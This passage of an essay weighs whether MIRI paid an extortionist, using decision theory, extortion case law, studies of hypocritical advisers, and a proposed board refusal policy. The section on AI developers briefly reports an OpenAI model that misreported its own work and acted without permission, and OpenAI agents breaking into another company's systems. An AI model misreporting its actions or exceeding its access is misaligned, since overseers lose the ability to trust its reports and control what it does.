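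Claimants can't avoid the problem by not naming a sum. In *Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), a California court held that a demand was extortion even though it named no sum, but the two sides' other messages had included a demand for money. Here too, the extortionate demand came with a threat to report wrongdoing unrelated to the claimant's own injury.

Most hard-nosed demands are lawful, however. The Supreme Court added in Flatley's case that rude or belligerent negotiations are not necessarily extortion, even if they include threats to sue, report a crime or publicise wrongdoing. *The Fine Line Between Protected Demand Letters and Extortion* (Shafir and Rosen, 2015) describes how lower courts have struggled to find the boundary. In a former employee's lawsuit against a lawyer, one appeal court held that any threat to report a crime is extortion if it comes with a demand for money, according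 to Hinshaw's *Extortionate Demand Letter Not Protected by Anti-SLAPP Statute*.

In *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), the California Court of Appeal was more lenient. A contractor's lawyer had answered a demand by suggesting that a lawsuit might lead to an investigation of the other side's business relationships. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the court found that a lawyer's letter is extortion as a matter of law only if it falls entirely outside ordinary professional conduct. Because the threat in this case came from the party that had received the demand, an organisation that follows Habryka's policy of raising the other side's costs would be wise to ask a lawyer which of its own threats are legal.

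These rulings came on early motions to dismiss lawsuits, so the courts were deciding whether the letters had legal protection, not whether to convict anybody. They show that a demand can be both a settlement offer and extortion. How to classify the demand on MIRI depends on its exact words and on what the former employee offered in return for payment, neither of which seems to be public. If the former employee asked only for money to drop an employment claim, a payment looks like an ordinary settlement, even though the website was up at the time. If the former employee offered to take down the website for a higher price, part of the payment was for silence.

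### Four versions of the facts

The rumours leave at least four possibilities open. FDT favours refusing to pay if a policy of refusing would prevent a large enough share of threats, while the reputation argument is only about what later extortionists learn.

| What happened | FDT | Reputation argument |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI paid nothing | Consistent with a policy of refusing, though refusing is not always right | Discourages later threats if outsiders hear of it and believe it |
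| MIRI paid less than the threat had cost | Can be better than refusing if most extortionists would foresee a loss | May attract people who can make a threat more cheaply |
| MIRI returned donations | Depends on whether it would have returned them without a threat | Attracts mainly other donors |
| MIRI paid more than the threat had cost | A mistake if refusing would have prevented enough threats | Attracts the most threats |

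Even if MIRI paid nothing, it may have made a concession. If the former employee wanted MIRI to stay silent about the affair, the confidentiality agreement provided that, and a later extortionist might want the same. The agreement also makes it hard for MIRI to publicise its refusal to pay. If potential extortionists believe the rumour that MIRI paid, it will attract some of the threats that a payer attracts.

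FDT does not forbid paying an extortionist less than the threat cost them, because an FDT agent can adopt any policy, including "pay only if the other side has lost more than it will get". Suppose that in the $50,000 case an organisation that always pays has a 20% chance of being threatened, one that never pays has a 1% chance, and one that follows this intermediate policy has a 3% chance. Their average costs are $10,000, $5,000 and 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500 respectively, so the intermediate policy is the best of the three. It becomes worse than refusal if the chance of a threat rises above 10%, which could easily happen if the organisation overestimates what extortionists spend. Someone like Bob, who can make the same threat for less money, is a bigger problem for the reputation argument.

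A charity that refunds any unhappy donor who asks is not rewarding threats, since a polite letter would work equally well. But if MIRI returned the money only because of the threat, the refund was a payment like any other. Someone who gave $20,000, spent $5,000 on a threat and got the donation back would be $5,000 poorer than before donating, but $15,000 better off than if they had donated and made no threat. The damage to MIRI's reputation would be limited, because people who have never given it money have no donation to reclaim.

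**A profitable payment.** This version best fits the critics' complaint, but it would not by itself prove that MIRI had gone against FDT. If the former employee would have made the threat out of anger, whatever MIRI's policy was, an FDT agent who expected the matter to stay private might pay. The reputation argument against paying is strongest here, especially if other former employees could make similar threats and were likely to hear what had happened.

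FDT's argument may apply better to a former employee than to a ransomware gang. A former employee knows how the directors reason, and may have heard them explain why one should never give in to blackmail. Their prediction of whether the directors would pay would then depend on how the directors decide, as the argument for refusing requires. But if the former employee expected a refusal and made a demand anyway, money was probably not the main motive. Otherwise, either the former employee misjudged the directors or the directors were more willing to pay than their theory suggested.

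If Habryka's account is accurate, it rules out only a settlement that left the former employee richer overall. It is compatible with any of the first three versions, and with the fourth if the employment dispute cost the former employee at least as much as they gained from the threat.

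## Whether paying damages an AI safety organisation's credibility

The forum commenter who criticised MIRI in June 2021 cared less about the money than about what paying it would reveal. People who do high-stakes work, the commenter argued, need to be able to follow through on what they believe is necessary. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. MIRI endorses FDT.
2. According to FDT, MIRI should not have made this payment.
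3. MIRI made it.
4. MIRI therefore does not act on its own beliefs.
5. Outsiders should not trust such an organisation when the stakes are higher.

MIRI takes FDT seriously. Its researchers have defended the theory in several papers, and the commenter called the claim about extortion fundamental to MIRI's approach. But a research paper doesn't commit MIRI to a policy. The commenter also cited Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which appeared in 2017. If the dispute ended in 2015, as another commenter reported, MIRI settled before that paper appeared and can't have been ignoring it.

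Soares and Fallenstein had argued for refusing blackmail in 2014, so some people at MIRI probably held that view by then. Their example was an AI system whose source code the blackmailer could read. Someone could build such a system to refuse and, without contradicting herself, pay a human extortionist who had only a rough idea of what she would do.

The next two steps are weaker. FDT rules out the payment only if a policy of refusing would have prevented enough threats, and accounts conflict over whether MIRI paid. Suppose an outsider gives the first step a 90% chance of being true, and each of the next two a 50% chance if the steps before it are true. The chance that MIRI acted against its own theory is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%. A critic who has talked to the people involved may reasonably put it higher.

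### Disbelief, weakness and outside constraints

If MIRI did pay when FDT said it shouldn't, the critics' conclusion still depends on why.

The directors may not have believed the theory. If so, they acted on their real beliefs, and any fault lay in letting donors think they believed something else. Their disbelief would be bad for MIRI's research on decision theory in particular, because outsiders have less reason to rely on an argument if the people who know it best won't rely on it when their own money is at risk.

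Or they may have believed the theory but lost their nerve, as the commenter charges. This is the most worrying explanation for anyone who expects MIRI to resist pressure later, since a dispute over dangerous AI would probably bring far more pressure. But a board that pays to end an exhausting quarrel may still hold firm when more is at stake, for example by refusing to publish research that it thinks could kill people.

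The directors may also have had little choice. Another participant in the 2021 exchange suggested that funders and advisers limit what MIRI can do when it might be sued. Lawyers may advise that a trial would cost more than a settlement, and directors have a duty to look after a charity's money. The commenter replied that some funders had been convinced MIRI would never pay, so they were unlikely to have pressed it to do so. Both could be right, since funders don't all want the same thing.

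If lawyers can overrule the board on whether to pay an extortionist, the directors are less to blame for a payment. That is less reassuring to people who depend on the organisation, because the lawyers may also be able to stop the board from issuing a warning that might provoke a lawsuit. This problem is easier to fix than a lack of courage among the directors, though, because the organisation can change who makes the decision.

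A payment is only moderate evidence that an organisation's directors are weak, because resolute directors may also pay, either because of outside constraints or because their decision theory allows it. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the directors act on their beliefs under pressure, and that directors who do would pay in 30% of disputes like this one, while weak directors would pay in 80%. Learning of a payment should lower the observer's confidence to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.24), or about 47%. If the observer then learns that an insurer controlled the decision and would have settled for any client, their confidence should return to 70%.

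### What donors had relied on

The commenter mentioned one long-standing supporter, quoted in the critics' open letter, who had given MIRI almost $50,000. Donors like this may have given partly because they thought they were supporting people who would never give in to a threat. If so, a payment would show that they had misjudged what they were supporting, however good the research was.

But the commenter did not claim that MIRI had promised donors it would refuse to pay. They seem to have inferred that it would refuse from what its researchers wrote and from its reputation for taking ideas seriously. Disappointing an expectation is less serious than breaking a promise, although an organisation that knows its donors hold a false belief, and benefits from it, ought to correct them.

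The participant who had made the charitable suggestion thought that the allegations, even if largely true, were not an overwhelming reason to stop supporting MIRI, because it seemed to be doing good technical work. They asked whether any other organisation did similarly good work without facing similar allegations. That is a sensible question, because a donor has to compare MIRI with the alternatives.

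Someone else in the exchange recalled Yudkowsky's view that good people can build a bad AI if their method is mistaken, and that a sound enough method could produce a good AI even from an unpromising start. On that view, the directors' character matters less than whether their research is right. Anyone with the training can check a proof, and it is no less valid if its author once paid a blackmailer.

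Much of what an AI safety organisation offers is harder to check than a theorem. When MIRI tells the public that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, most listeners can't assess the argument and have to decide whether to trust the speaker. A promise to keep dangerous results secret requires even more trust, because the public might never find out that someone had broken it. A payment should therefore do little damage to the credibility of a theorem, more to that of a warning, and most to that of a promise. Experiments could test whether real audiences make these distinctions.

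### Advisers who break their own advice

The best-known experiments are about climate scientists. In a 2016 study, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read one of 18 short fictional accounts of a talk by a leading climate researcher. The researcher advises the audience to fly less and use less energy at home. In some versions, a listener then asks about the researcher's own habits, and the answer is embarrassing. Buying carbon offsets helped the researcher's image but did not fully repair it, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016).

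Participants answered six questions about the researcher's credibility, and the experimenters combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. A researcher with a modest, efficient home averaged +0.55, and one with a large home and a high energy bill averaged 0.00. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and got +0.51 and +0.07.

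The fall of 0.44 partly reflects the questions used to measure credibility. One of the six asks whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice, and a participant who has just read that it isn't will naturally say so. If everyone moved from the top to the bottom of the scale on that question alone, the score would fall by 0.33. Some of the fall therefore comes from participants noticing the inconsistency, which doesn't necessarily mean they doubted the researcher's expertise.

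The 2019 study also measured support for the policy the researcher recommended, which is closer to measuring whether people reject the message. Participants rated one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax, on a five-point scale. When the researcher had a wasteful home, average support fell by about 0.2 points for five of the policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, it fell by only 0.07, which could have been chance. People seem to lower their opinion of the researcher much more than their support for the policy, so a donor who separates MIRI's conduct from its research is not unusual.

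Participants also seem to make allowances for constraints. They minded wasteful homes more than frequent flying, even though, as *No One's Perfect* in Behavioral Scientist points out, flying is a much bigger part of a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying because the job seems to require it. By analogy, donors might forgive a settlement that an insurer insisted on more readily than one the directors chose freely, but only if they knew the insurer had insisted.

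These are survey answers about an imaginary stranger, and Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effects last or whether people act on them. Some evidence about behaviour comes from research, cited in Sparkman (2020), on campaigns for household solar panels. Advocates who had no panels recruited fewer residents than advocates who did. Owners may have done better partly because they know more about solar panels and are keener to talk about them.

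Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, proposed that one reason inconsistency bothers people is that condemning a wrong makes the speaker look virtuous, so a hypocrite has gained a good reputation by deception. They tested this in five studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 people read about misconduct such as cheating in an exam, and thought better of a character who condemned it only if they had no information about how the character behaved.

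The second study found that condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In the third, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if that person had condemned the practice than if they had falsely denied doing it.

This might explain why some donors were so sure about MIRI. A paper arguing that only a badly designed agent pays blackmailers could be more convincing than a promise to refuse, even though it contains no such promise. But the papers treat paying as a mistake in reasoning, whereas the characters in the experiments morally condemned cheats, so readers probably draw weaker conclusions about an author's character from the papers.

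In the fourth study, some characters condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no more harshly than characters who committed the same wrong and said nothing about the subject. In the fifth study, admitting to a different but equally serious offence did not help. An organisation that says "we think one should refuse, but we might not manage it" should therefore lose little extra credibility if it later pays.

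The public may like a refusal policy with exceptions less than an absolute one, at least until the organisation breaks the absolute policy. Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine studied people who take nuanced positions on honesty. In a summary for SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, they conclude that hypocrisy damages a person's reputation, but admitting to moral nuance damages it more. An exception in a refusal policy is closer to saying "lying is sometimes right" than to saying "lying is always wrong, though I sometimes lie".

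None of these experiments involved a research organisation, a large donation or a confidential settlement. Donors usually know far more about a charity than participants knew about the fictional researcher, so a single fact should change their opinion less. But the participants had lost nothing, whereas a donor who gave $50,000 may feel cheated. The experiments make it likely that a known payment would damage MIRI's credibility, but the size of the effect in a climate survey is a poor guide to the size of that damage.

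### One safety standard kept and another weakened

AI developers also make promises that may become expensive to keep. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's standard, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

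OpenAI shelved the model even though it had left itself room to relax its safety requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it might adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics disliked the clause, but outsiders knew in advance when the company might lower its standards.

Giving up a finished product is better evidence of resolve than any statement of principle. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself. The company also had reasons to look careful, since its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

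The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out thresholds of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

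Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for revising its policy. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It chose not to keep the old wording and define the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, because it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and non-binding public goals on which Anthropic says it will grade itself.

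Anthropic made the change openly, before the company reached the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. On Jordan and colleagues' account, this is much better than keeping the pledge on paper and quietly ignoring it, because nobody who reads the new policy will be misled. But people who had trusted the company because of the 2023 pledge were in much the same position as MIRI's disappointed donors. The episode also shows that a commitment does little to bind an organisation that can rewrite it once it becomes clear what keeping it would require.

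Both companies have mixed records. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's own rules still allow it to relax its requirements. Outsiders can see that a model has not gone on sale and can compare two versions of a policy, but they have no similar way to check a confidential settlement.

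### What confidentiality hides

Suppose one organisation refuses to pay an extortionist and another pays, and both sign agreements not to discuss the matter. Outsiders cannot tell which one paid. The organisation that refused bears the consequences of refusing but gets no credit for it, and donors cannot reward it.

In a later discussion of the MIRI dispute, one participant said that the silence of Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had convinced them that the accusations were true. But if organisations that paid are as likely to sign an agreement to stay silent as those that refused, silence is not evidence of payment.

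Partial denials may make matters worse. Habryka said that the former employee had not ended up with more money, and another participant found this wording so oddly specific that they suspected a payment. If no money changed hands and the agreement allowed someone to say so, saying it plainly would have prevented that suspicion.

Before signing a settlement, an organisation can insist on terms that let it disclose whether it paid and roughly how much, while keeping the accusations and the names private. The other side may want more money in return, or may refuse to settle, so these terms are worth insisting on only if the organisation has a policy that outsiders could not otherwise check.

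### A refusal policy that outsiders could believe

An organisation that would pay an extortionist can still announce that it never pays. The announcement is believable only if breaking it is likely to be expensive. In the case of the stolen correspondence, paying saves the organisation $450,000 on average. If donors who learned of a payment would withdraw $600,000, directors who care only about the financial costs will refuse to pay if they think the chance of exposure is above 75%. With a confidential settlement and no outside checks, the chance may be closer to 10%, in which case they will pay.

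The board should adopt the policy before any threat arrives and publish it with a date. If it announces the policy while negotiating, an extortionist will take it for a bargaining position. The board should also make the policy slow to change. Anthropic lists three further versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the three months or so after version 3.0. Frequent revision may be sensible for a policy about fast-moving technology, but a refusal policy is a very weak commitment if the board can repeal it in an afternoon. The board could provide that any change takes effect after six months and does not apply to demands already received.

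The policy also has to specify who decides whether to pay. The person a secret would embarrass has the strongest reason to pay, especially with the organisation's money, and in a small charity that person may well be the director. The board could give the decision to two or three trustees and exclude anyone the threat concerns. Whoever talks to the extortionist should not be able to approve a payment. Lawyers and insurers also need to see the policy in advance, or the board may discover during a crisis that its insurance contract lets someone else settle.

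OpenAI's arrangements show how easily such a rule can be left vague. OpenAI names an internal advisory group and a board committee that deal with safety decisions, but writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. A rule on extortion would be better if it required that review.

Few boards would refuse to pay in every case, so an honest policy needs exceptions, perhaps for when somebody's life is in danger. The policy also needs a rule for threats that come with a genuine legal claim, as the one against MIRI may have. The board could ask an independent lawyer who doesn't know about the threat to estimate what the claim is worth, and never settle for more than that. A claimant with a good case would then get what the case was worth, and would gain nothing by adding a threat.

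If the organisation states exceptions, extortionists will look for targets that qualify, as they might under a payment ban with exemptions. The board should therefore choose exceptions that would be difficult or dangerous for an extortionist to bring about. Huppert and colleagues' finding also suggests that some donors will think less of a policy with exceptions than of a flat refusal, though they would probably think even less of a flat refusal that turned out to have exceptions.

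Finally, the organisation should disclose the demands it receives. A yearly statement such as "we received three demands and paid none" reveals no secrets and shows later extortionists how the organisation has responded. An outside auditor could check the statement against the accounts. Payments are easier to check than demands, which directors could simply not mention, but donors and extortionists most want to know about payments.

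A policy like this could also help an organisation that has already paid. In a further experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a climate researcher who used to waste energy or fly constantly but had since cut back. Participants found this researcher about as credible as one who had always had a small carbon footprint, even if the reform was only partial. But an organisation's reform would be harder to see than solar panels on a researcher's roof, because nobody can tell whether a board has really changed until another extortionist makes a demand.

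A board that is unwilling to publish its exceptions may do better with no policy. The table gives invented figures for an extortionist's estimate of the chance that an organisation will pay an ordinary demand.

| What the extortionist has heard | Estimated chance of payment |
|---|---|
| The organisation has no policy | 50% |
| It has a refusal policy, and nobody knows of a payment | 10% |
| It has a refusal policy, and it paid once under a published exception | 15% |
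| It has a refusal policy, and it paid once without explanation | 80% |

An extortionist who needs a 60% chance of payment to cover his costs would leave the organisation alone if it had no policy, but would threaten it after an unexplained payment, because he would conclude that its public refusals are a bluff. The directors may have had a good reason to pay, such as a threat to somebody's life, but if they mention that exception only afterwards, neither he nor the donors can tell it from an excuse.
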